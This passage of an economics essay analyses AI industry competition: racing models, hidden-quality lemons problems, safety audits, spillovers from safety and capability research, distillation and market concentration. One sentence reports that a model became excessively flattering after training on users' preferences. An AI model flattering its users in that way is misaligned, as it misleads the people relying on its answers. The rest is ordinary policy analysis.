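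Many forecasters would consider even 25 per cent too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and forecasters thought rapid progress would make one roughly five times as likely. Catastrophe there means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, while Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of control during a fast transition, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

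If the risk is below about 11.8 per cent, the calibration fails because firms would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. The third of the danger that each firm takes into account is too small to make it wait. By Gan's formulas, the industry as a whole would still gain by cutting research from 50 per cent of computing power unless the risk were below about 4 per cent. Between these two levels of risk, firms therefore go faster than they would jointly choose, but the contest isn't needed to explain it.

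The calibration also fails if:

- the transition takes less than about 13 months;
- the initial pause would leave the risk above about 49 per cent;
- models in use, as opposed to training, account for more than about 79 per cent of the danger.

A short transition concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and firms have more reason to hurry through it. No value of κ then makes 50 per cent research an equilibrium. This is awkward for Gan, because some of the forecasts he cites have medians as short as 9 months. If κ stays at 0.075, firms facing a 9- or 12-month transition set research at the 95 per cent limit.

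### Customers and outsiders

The common rule counts only the firms' gains and losses, but it can be extended to include losses to customers and outsiders. At the racing pace, one more month of delay for everyone is worth 8 per cent of the industry's total value to the firms, after discounting. For racing to be right for society, customers would have to lose more than that from each month of delay, even if outsiders lost nothing in a catastrophe. If outsiders lost ten times what the industry is worth, customers would have to lose about 90 per cent of the industry's value for each month of delay. Racing is therefore hard to defend at a 75 per cent risk. The 69-month rule is harder to judge, because the firms gain little from the last few months of delay and customers might lose more than that.

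Gan's companion paper does count customers' services, but it models a single regulated firm with no rivals. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the transition, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the transition. Some of the danger in the racing model therefore comes from holding safety research at 5 per cent, and firms could reduce that danger without slowing down.

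### Whether 18 months is gradual

Eighteen months is enough for firms to respond to one another. At the recent rate, about 11 new models would take the lead in that time, but only about two would do so in the last three months, when capability rises through the second half of its range and most of the danger occurs. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project contrasts a transition of about a decade with one of a single year, and worries that governments would have too little time to deal with policy. By that standard, 18 months is close to the fast case.

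The common rule doesn't make the dangerous part of development gradual either. Under Gan's formulas, firms that hold research at 0.06 per cent take about 64 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only five months to cover the second. The second half takes less time because firms by then have far more computing power and their models speed up research several times over. The risk falls because safety researchers have had five years to prepare, but courts and legislators have only five months to respond to the most capable systems.

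The AI Futures Project objects to constant research shares because they add most of their delay at low capability levels, where extra time is worth least. A limit that tightened as capability rose would spread the delay better, but Gan's model of competing firms doesn't allow one. If the full-speed transition were slowed to 36 months and κ stayed the same, firms would choose 33 per cent research and the risk would still be 66 per cent. At full speed, the second half of the transition would take only about four months, instead of three.

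## Safety that buyers cannot see

Gan's model of competing labs fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, so it leaves out any influence customers might have on that share. In many industries, customers get firms to spend more on safety by paying more for safer products, but they can do this only if they know which products are safer.

### The lemons argument

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what happens when buyers can't tell how good a product is. His example was the used-car market, where bad cars ("lemons") look the same as good ones. A seller with a good car would like to prove it, but the buyer can't rely on the seller's word and may not buy (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

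Suppose extra safety in an AI model is worth $10 a month to a customer and costs the developer $6 to supply, so that supplying it would create a gain of $4 for the two to share. If customers cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones but believe that half are safe, they will pay $5 extra for any model. A careful developer then loses $1 per customer, while a careless one gains $5. Careful developers stop supplying the safety or leave the market, customers notice that fewer models are safe, and the extra payment falls to zero. Starting with more trust wouldn't help, because even if customers believed that every model was safe and paid the full $10, each developer could collect it without spending the $6.

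This failure can happen without a race or harm to outsiders. Competition can make it worse, because a careful developer has to charge more than its rivals for a model that looks no better.

If developers could prove at no cost how safe their models were, this market failure would disappear. The safest developer would publish its results to justify a higher price. The next safest would then publish too, so that customers didn't mistake it for a less safe one, and eventually only the least safe would stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this process usually stops early. Sellers publish favourable results, delay or hide unfavourable ones, and make their products hard to compare.

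### What customers learn by using a model

Customers can discover some faults themselves. A company that sends a model 10,000 requests a month will see about 100 errors if the error rate is 1 per cent and 200 if it is 2 per cent, so it can soon tell the difference. But if a serious failure happens once in 10 million requests, the same company will see one about every 83 years.

Repeat purchases give developers a reason to prevent the faults that customers notice. Suppose a developer earns $3 a month from a customer if it is careful and $9 if it secretly saves the $6. Let q be the monthly rate at which customers discover the carelessness and leave. Let d be the monthly rate at which the developer discounts future profit, plus the rate at which customers leave for other reasons. Being careful is more profitable if

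3/d > 9/(d + q), or q > 2d.

If d is 1 per cent, q only has to be above 2 per cent, which it easily is for unreliable answers and bad advice. For a fault that a customer would notice once in ten years, q is about 0.8 per cent, which is too low.

Customers can punish a careless developer only if they can switch to a rival, but competition also gives a developer less reason to protect its reputation if it expects to lose its customers soon or earns little from them. If a further 10 per cent of customers leave every month because a rival has released a better model, d rises to 11 per cent and q must exceed 22 per cent. If rivals also force the careful developer's margin down from $3 to $1, q must exceed 66 per cent.

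Customers can also learn from one another. The failure that one company sees every 83 years would occur about once a month among a thousand similar companies, and a single news report could lead many of them to leave the developer. Gradual progress gives such reports time to accumulate, but this doesn't help if the harm falls on people other than the customers, or if nobody recognises the failure, as when a model writes code with a security flaw that a criminal exploits two years later.

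### An experiment with hidden quality

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment to see how people choose between AI systems of unknown quality. Participants did three tasks, one of which was detecting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, the second of which represented how well it would handle new cases. The researchers varied how many of the systems were lemons, meaning low-quality systems. Some participants saw neither score, others saw only accuracy, and one group that faced many lemons saw both.

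Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when there were few lemons and too much when there were many. They learned only slightly over ten rounds. They kept delegating even when it made them worse off, which casts doubt on the idea that customers will punish a bad market by leaving it.

Showing the accuracy score helped people avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in their number, though it helped less when lemons were very common. Even when they saw both scores, participants delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and ended up around 20 per cent worse off than if they had delegated them all. The researchers chose the systems, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to information but not whether developers would respond by making better systems.

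### Business customers who pay for accidents

Many buyers of AI are companies that use it in their own products and lose money when it fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several such companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. The paper assumes that everyone knows how safe the AI is, so its results show which problems would remain if buyers had full information.

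The provider first collects an amount n of safety training data. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm adds an amount k of its own safety data, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β is how fast those costs fall as data accumulates. The provider's data is less relevant to each firm's task than the firm's own data, so ρ is between 0 and 1. But every firm benefits from the provider's data, and none benefits from another firm's data.

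A firm adds data until the last item costs as much as it saves. This happens when its total effective data, k + n^ρ, reaches a target of

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an item of data and A is how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises by one. If the provider supplies less, the firm adds more to reach the same target.

Competition raises the firms' target above the industry optimum because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals (business stealing). The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five firms, with β = 1. It also compares the firms' target with the level that maximises market welfare, which is profits plus customers' gains from the products.

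| Similarity of the firms' products (0 to 1) | Target compared with industry optimum | Target compared with market-welfare optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| 0.8 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

More safety than the industry wants can therefore be about right once we include customers' interests. Market welfare still leaves out accident harm that the firms don't pay for. Including that harm usually raises the best level of safety. But safer models are cheaper to use, so firms sell more, and if training can't remove most of the harm, the additional sales can do more damage than the training prevents.

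However, more competitors don't necessarily make products safer. When there are more firms, each sells less and so gains less from cutting its unit cost. With similarity at 0.5, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 per cent, even though the new target is further above what the firms would choose jointly.

### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's data saves money for all the firms, but the provider pays to collect it before bargaining over the fee, so it keeps only part of the saving. If it keeps half under a subscription fee and ρ is 0.5, then by Tsoy's formulas it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each bargains separately and has no reason to pay for the others' savings.

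Fees per token (the unit of text by which providers usually charge) make this worse. In the five-firm example with similarity at 0.5, each dollar a firm pays in these fees costs it about $1.17, because the higher unit cost also reduces its sales. The provider can therefore charge less in total, and its data falls to 18 per cent of the industry optimum.

This underinvestment makes safety more expensive, because every firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. It doesn't make the final products less safe as long as the firms add data of their own. If the provider does all the safety work, it may do more than the industry optimum. It still keeps only part of the gain, but firms will now pay extra for safety because it helps them take customers from one another. In the same example, with a subscription fee and half the gain going to the provider, the provider values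 safety 17 per cent more than the industry does.

The provider would choose differently if firms couldn't observe its data before agreeing a fee. The fee couldn't then depend on the data, so the provider would collect nothing beyond the model's baseline. The firms would expect this and do the work themselves, if they could measure how safe the result was. If they couldn't, the lemons problem would return in full.

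Making the provider liable for part of the firms' existing accident costs does not change safety in Tsoy's model, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. New liability encourages safety by making each accident more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, which leaves less to gain from safety. The first effect outweighs the second if training can prevent most of the accidents.

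These results apply to ordinary errors, which become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, so the model is no evidence that customers will make providers prevent it. The model also has a single provider, which is a poor fit for an industry with several frontier developers. Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, as long as firms find it costly to switch. If switching were free, the providers would compete away their profits until only one remained. But in this short extension, a rival provider only improves a firm's bargaining position, and providers don't compete by offering safer systems.

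### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the firms never reduces safety. A standard below the firms' target changes nothing, while a higher one makes them add more data, and the provider still collects at least as much as before. A very strict standard, however, could lead firms to stop using AI. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) conclude in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that weak standards can reduce safety.

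The model has a provider and a specialist company that adapts the provider's AI for a particular use. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Before investing, the two companies agree how to divide the revenue. With an equal split, each adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50 and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

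Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The provider can then contribute nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist earns only about 0.005, just enough to stay in business, while the provider's profit rises to 0.245. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard lowers safety in this way whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue.

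Laufer's and Tsoy's models differ mainly in how the downstream company responds when the provider does less. Without regulation, Laufer's specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever it receives, so a provider that cuts back gets a less safe product and less revenue. The standard removes this penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms do so anyway, because they can buy more data at a constant price until they reach their target, whereas each further addition costs Laufer's specialist more than the last.

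Tsoy also attributes the difference to how the companies bargain. In Tsoy's model, a provider that leaves more work to its customers can charge them less, whereas in Laufer's it keeps the same share of revenue. This matters most for strict standards, because a weak standard has no effect on firms that would exceed it anyway.

Which model is more realistic depends on the type of safety. A travel agency can probably buy more examples of good legal disclaimers at a steady price. Removing a dangerous capability from someone else's AI model is likely to become much harder as the standard rises, which is closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption. They also show that regulating both companies can help everyone. With standards of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies could not rely on a voluntary agreement to meet these standards,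 because once the provider had invested, the specialist would do better by adding less safety.

### What buyers can see now

Buyers can currently see only part of what they need to know. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their companies and main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

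Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For this reason, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, advises caution in comparing the scores. Adding companies can't have lowered the individual scores of Meta, which lost 29 points, or OpenAI, which lost 14, but the new questions might have. The clearest evidence that developers became less transparent is that some stopped publishing facts they had published before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

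Developers tend to disclose what helps them sell. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that developers scored highest on user interfaces, capabilities and basic facts about models, and noted that this information makes a model easier and more appealing to use. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sold mainly to businesses. Business buyers may be better at demanding information, but companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored higher.

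Test results are less informative than they look. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of new questions correctly, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68 per cent, and a buyer who does not know the overlap cannot correct the figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that new safety benchmarks have expanded, but that responsible-AI infrastructure as a whole is not keeping pace with deployment.

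More recent grades vary widely between developers. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. The other six companies received grades between D+ and D−. Eight of the nine did better on information sharing than on risk assessment, where the best grade was C+. Part of the problem is therefore that developers haven't done enough assessment, which publishing more wouldn't fix by itself.

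Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify, so a company that doesn't respond isn't necessarily hiding something. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* also notes that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform.

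Public promises do not reliably show buyers which developers are careful. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers found weakened or abandoned commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A promise helps buyers identify a careful developer only if a careless one would lose too much by making the same promise. A careless developer loses little by making a promise it can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient.

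### What an audit needs to work

An independent audit can solve the lemons problem without being perfect. In the original example, suppose customers pay the full $10 extra for a certified model. A careful developer gains $4 after paying for safety, while a careless one gains $10 if it gets the certificate. Being careful is therefore more profitable on average if auditors pass fewer than 40 per cent of unsafe models.

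Certification stops favouring careful developers if a developer that fails one audit can try another auditor. If each auditor passes 30 per cent of unsafe models, a careless developer expects to gain $3 from one attempt. With a second attempt allowed after a failure, and auditors who judge independently, its chance of a certificate rises to 51 per cent and its expected gain to $5.10. That is more than the careful developer gains, even though neither auditor has become less strict.

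In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs at AI companies. They argue that auditors need secure access to confidential material, such as training processes, governance records and the models' internal workings, and should examine the whole company. An audit limited to released products would miss a dangerous system that the company uses only internally.

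Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The first is the best that current practice achieves. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth. Buyers can therefore get some protection against careless developers now, but much less against a developer that deliberately misleads its auditor.

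Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit conclusions should expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true, with automated monitoring between full reviews. Buyers would learn little from an annual certificate if the developer had replaced the model several times since the audit.

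If the developer pays the auditor and can choose another next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Customers would prefer a strict auditor, but each would rather let others pay and read the report for free. A levy on all developers, with an independent body assigning the auditors, would avoid both problems, though developers might lobby that body. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", similar to the American board that oversees financial auditors, because buyers can't easily see whether an audit was thorough. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from its proposals, but auditors paid by the developers they assess still have a conflict of interest.

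Other industries provide some evidence that verified information works. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards in healthcare were less successful, because some providers improved their results by avoiding risky patients. An AI developer could similarly improve its results by training its model for the auditor's tests. Most of the evidence also comes from products that are much easier to inspect than AI.

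Audits must also cost less than the $4 gain per customer. Much of the cost is the same however many customers a developer has. An audit programme costing $12 million a year adds $1 a month per customer for a developer with a million customers, but $10 for one with 100,000. The smaller developer might therefore be unable to afford to prove that its product is safe, even if it is.

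## Copied research, large fixed costs and market power

Research, training and audits each cost a developer about the same however many customers it has. Research and training cost far more than audits, and the developer may never earn that money back if rivals can copy the results cheaply. If they can't, it may be able to charge high prices for years.

### Too little research or too much

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would raise a developer's profit by $90 million, $40 million of which would come from customers it took from rivals. The developer's customers would gain $60 million beyond what they pay, and rivals would save $50 million by copying the results. The developer would lose $10 million, so it doesn't go ahead. The $40 million is a transfer from rivals and adds nothing to the total benefit, so the project is worth 90 − 40 + 60 + 50 = $160 million to society.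 That exceeds the $100 million cost, so dropping the project is a market failure.

Firms can also do too much research. If the $100 million project raised the developer's profit by $120 million before research costs, the developer would go ahead, even if $80 million of that profit was taken from rivals. If customers gained $30 million and imitators $10 million, the total gain to society would be $80 million, which is less than the project cost. A firm undervalues research when customers and imitators gain more than its rivals lose, and overvalues it when they gain less.

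In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. A firm that expected to keep 2.2 per cent would pay for a project only if its value to society was at least 45 times its cost. The estimate is an average over half a century of American business, though, and it doesn't measure how much of the innovators' profit came at rivals' expense.

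Nick Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They used patents to find companies working on similar technology, and sales to find companies competing for the same customers. When a company did more research, others working on similar technology became more productive, while its competitors lost market value. The first effect was larger. They estimated the return on research at about 55 per cent for society and 21 per cent for the company that paid for it, so companies were doing too little research.

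The result may not carry over to frontier developers, which use similar methods and compete for the same customers. Both effects are probably stronger among them than among average companies, and the estimate doesn't show which would be larger.

### Capability research

The 55 per cent return to society also leaves out harm to people who had no part in the research. On those figures, another $100 million of research brings society $55 million a year and the company $21 million. If it also caused those people more than $34 million a year of expected harm, society's return would be lower than the company's, and companies would be doing too much research.

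Copying could be useful because it makes capability research less profitable, which offsets some of the pressure to race. In Gan's model, immediate publication of all capability research removes that pressure entirely. A subsidy that makes sense for battery research could therefore do harm if it paid for more dangerous AI models.

Copying hasn't stopped companies from investing. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 put the figure at $660 billion. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, and much of the rest serves customers rather than research. Still, these figures show little sign of a shortage of capability investment.

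### Safety research

Companies have less to gain from safety research if customers can't see the result. Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals in a model would cost $30 million to develop. It would be worth $12 million to each of five developers and $200 million to outsiders. No developer would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $60 million to the five together and $260 million to society as a whole.

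A developer that worked out the method might struggle to sell it to the others. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge an idea until they have seen it, and by then they may not need to pay for it. Each developer would also prefer to wait for another to do the work.

If somebody pays for such a method, sharing it should be fairly easy. The developer gives up little by publishing something that doesn't attract customers, and it benefits if the method prevents a rival from having a disaster that would have hurt the whole industry. The main problem is that too little of this kind of safety research gets done.

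Safety that customers notice has the opposite problem. A developer will pay for a technique that stops its coding agent from deleting files, because the technique brings in business, but the developer then has a reason to keep it secret. Suppose the technique costs $5 million and earns the developer $20 million. If sharing it would also prevent $8 million of losses among the customers of each of four rivals, secrecy causes $32 million of avoidable losses. Subsidizing the research would achieve little, because the developer would have done it anyway.

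Some safety findings also speed up progress in capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Suppose a technique of this kind cuts the chance of an accident per use by 20 per cent, but makes the model useful enough that people use it 30 per cent more. The expected number of accidents rises by 4 per cent. The extra use may be worth the additional accidents, but developers don't need public money to pursue it.

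Research is therefore most likely to go unfunded if it mainly protects outsiders and doesn't improve the product. Calling a project safety research doesn't show that it meets both conditions, and developers applying for a subsidy would have a strong incentive to claim that it does.

### Open weights and distillation

Rivals can benefit from a developer's research without reading it. If the developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough processors can sell access to the model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this using data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models. In late 2025, at least ten companies were selling access to each of 14 open models.

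This competition affects prices. The price of an open model changed in 10.5 per cent of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed models. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores. The company that trained an open model therefore earns little from selling access to it. It may still gain if it sells cloud computing or advertising, or if outsiders improve the model for free. But a company with no other business would find it hard to recover its costs.

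A developer that keeps its model's weights secret can still be copied by distillation, in which another company trains its own model to imitate the first model's answers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and charges $10 per million tokens. A rival could buy 10 billion tokens of answers for $100,000. The rival would still need a capable model to train, and that model wouldn't learn everything the original can do, but the developer would have received only $100,000 for helping to create a competitor.

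Developers can ban distillation in their terms of service, block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check the model's work, so protecting research this way can worsen the problem of hidden quality. Open weights make inspection easier, but anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards.

### Why the price has to exceed the cost of serving

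Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and customers will buy 500 trillion tokens before it becomes obsolete. The table shows the average cost if several developers each train such a model and share the market equally.

| Developers | Tokens each sells | Cost per million tokens, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 trillion | $4 |
| 2 | 250 trillion | $6 |
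| 5 | 100 trillion | $12 |

One developer can serve this market more cheaply than two, which makes it a natural monopoly. Once a model exists, the efficient price for a million tokens is the $2 it costs to serve them, because anyone who values them at more than that should be able to get them. But a developer that charged $2 would never recover the $1 billion it spent on training, and no developer would train the model if it expected to charge that price. A price above the cost of serving is therefore not enough to show a market failure. That depends on how far above cost the price is and how long it stays there.

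A larger market reduces the cost advantage of having one developer. If customers bought ten times as many tokens, the average cost would be $2.20 with one developer and $3 with five. Customers might find competition and a choice of models worth the extra 80 cents.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the market is already large enough. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5, $5 billion to serve its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. If these figures are annual, the developer earns about $420 million a month after serving costs and recovers the training cost in about two and a half months. The best open-weight models trail by about four months on average, so the developer would still recover its training cost even if it stopped making any profit once an equally good open model appeared, though not if training cost $3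 billion.

Training costs may well rise to that level, because developers choose how much to spend. John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms compete by spending on quality, a bigger market can lead each firm to spend more instead of attracting more firms. This is a serious problem for Goldstein and Salib's comparison of training cost with market size. Some data fit Sutton's account. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models in both April and December 2025, although the market was growing fast. The number of open-model developers had reached 75 by then. Eight months is a short time, however, and new developers of closed models may yet appear.

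### Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration

INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of research by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes a market that looked fiercely competitive in October 2024. Fourteen companies had made models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost.

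They don't expect the price war to last. If prices cover only running costs, firms can't recover the cost of training, so some must eventually leave, merge or find a way to charge more. A price war is good for customers while it continues, but it can leave them with fewer suppliers.

The firms that remain in the market benefit from their scale. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and good data and skilled researchers are scarce. Developers can also adapt a single model for jobs from copy-editing to medical diagnosis, so those with many kinds of customers can spread the training cost more widely.

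Korinek and Vipra also warn that a lead could grow because of user data, switching costs and developers' use of their best AI in their own research. Choi and colleagues gave the same reasons for an early lead lasting.

Goldstein and Salib think the argument about user data is out of date. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and learns from its successes. This method depends more on well-designed problems and virtual environments than on records of what customers typed. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as when OpenAI found that one of its models had become excessively flattering. They concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn jobs in the physical world.

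### What happened to entry and prices

The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of models in use rose from 22 to 453, and the price of a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, but few of them stay in that position for more than a few months.

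The OECD nevertheless calls the market "highly oligopolistic". Most entrants are small, so the number of entrants reveals little about who makes the sales. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. This sum fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five. Despite this large fall, the market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 American merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800.

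Prices also haven't fallen equally for all models. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, but finds no clear decline for flagship models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in a later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of capability has fallen about a thousandfold. They had found in the earlier version that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because customers kept moving to better models.

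One would expect this if developers can charge a premium for being ahead but lose it once others catch up. It doesn't show that the premium is excessive. Flagship models often cost more to run because they reason at length before answering. Developers don't publish the cost of serving a token, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price is profit.

Customers' bills can rise even when prices fall. If the price of a token drops by 80 per cent but an AI agent uses ten times as many tokens for the same task, the task costs twice as much. The increase comes from using more tokens, so it isn't evidence of market power.

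### How readily customers switch

The leading models on OpenRouter change often. Demirer and colleagues found that the top ten models in late 2025 had only 20 per cent of the market four months earlier and hadn't existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. These market shares are better evidence of competition than test scores because they measure what customers used.

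Customers who change models sometimes stay with the same supplier. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took business from older Sonnet models. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90 per cent of their work with a single model. They seem to be trying alternatives more than dividing their work between models.

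Customers also pay much more for closed models than they would for open ones. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which achieved about 90 per cent of the closed models' performance. The paper cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would save $25 billion a year.

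The paper explains this partly by switching costs, such as losing a chat history or setting up tools and access rules again. But these costs can't easily explain behaviour on OpenRouter, where changing models takes little technical work. Customers there may find closed models better in ways the tests miss. A small difference in reliability can matter a lot to someone running an agent. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes it only 13 per cent of the time. If customers pay more because closed models work better for them, most of the $25 billion isn't waste.

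Estimates of how demand responds to price don't settle the matter. A firm that maximises profit sets its price so that

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / e,

where e is the percentage fall in its sales when it raises its price by 1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that e is just above 1 for a given model from a given provider. At 1.1, the formula implies that 91 per cent of the price is profit over marginal cost. That is hard to believe for open models that many companies sell. The estimate relies on price changes from one day to the next, and customers usually take longer than a day to change supplier.

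*State of AI* (2026), an industry study that also uses OpenRouter data, similarly finds that demand responds little to price and concludes that models are not yet a commodity. Businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists move to cheaper models.

People who subscribe to chatbots claim to be more sensitive to price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports how 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would respond to a 25 per cent price rise. Only 43.5 per cent would keep their plan, while 20.3 per cent would switch to a competitor, 14.5 per cent would stop using AI tools and the rest would move to a cheaper plan. If they all did as they said, OpenAI's revenue from them would fall by at least 24 per cent. But the sample is tiny, and saying you would cancel a subscription is easier than cancelling it.

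### Whether some market power is useful

Goldstein and Salib think the current degree of market power may be close to ideal. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. A firm with no competitors has little reason to improve, but a firm whose rivals copy everything immediately can't profit from improving, so innovation is fastest between these extremes. A frontier developer that can charge high prices for a few months has a reason to invest, and imitators then bring the price down.

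Goldstein and Salib expect imitation to stay cheap because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would then have an error only about 12 per cent higher. Better methods also halve the cost of training a given model about every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. Their main example is DeepSeek, which reported training a better model than GPT-4 for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the $5 million excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible.

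Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would oppose regulating it like an electricity company. A regulator that set prices and quality would have to predict which research was worth funding, and even leading experts disagree about that. They would rather let several companies make expensive bets, most of which will fail.

They also describe a future with much stronger competition. By 2045, four companies each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue but keep only 1 per cent, or $100 billion, as profit. It isn't clear who would then pay for frontier research, because the four companies' combined profits would be less than the five largest American technology firms are expected to invest in 2026. Customers would benefit, but competition seems to be well past the point where it encourages innovation.

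Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, accepts that too much competition can discourage innovation, but worries about too little competition. His main historical example is AT&T, whose telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs. Bell Labs produced many of the inventions behind modern electronics, but AT&T held back some inventions that threatened its business, including the answering machine. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by about 15 per cent.

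This case supports both sides, because the monopoly paid for the research and the settlement spread the results. But a government can surprise a company this way only once. If AI developers expected to have to give away their discoveries, they would invest less in making them.

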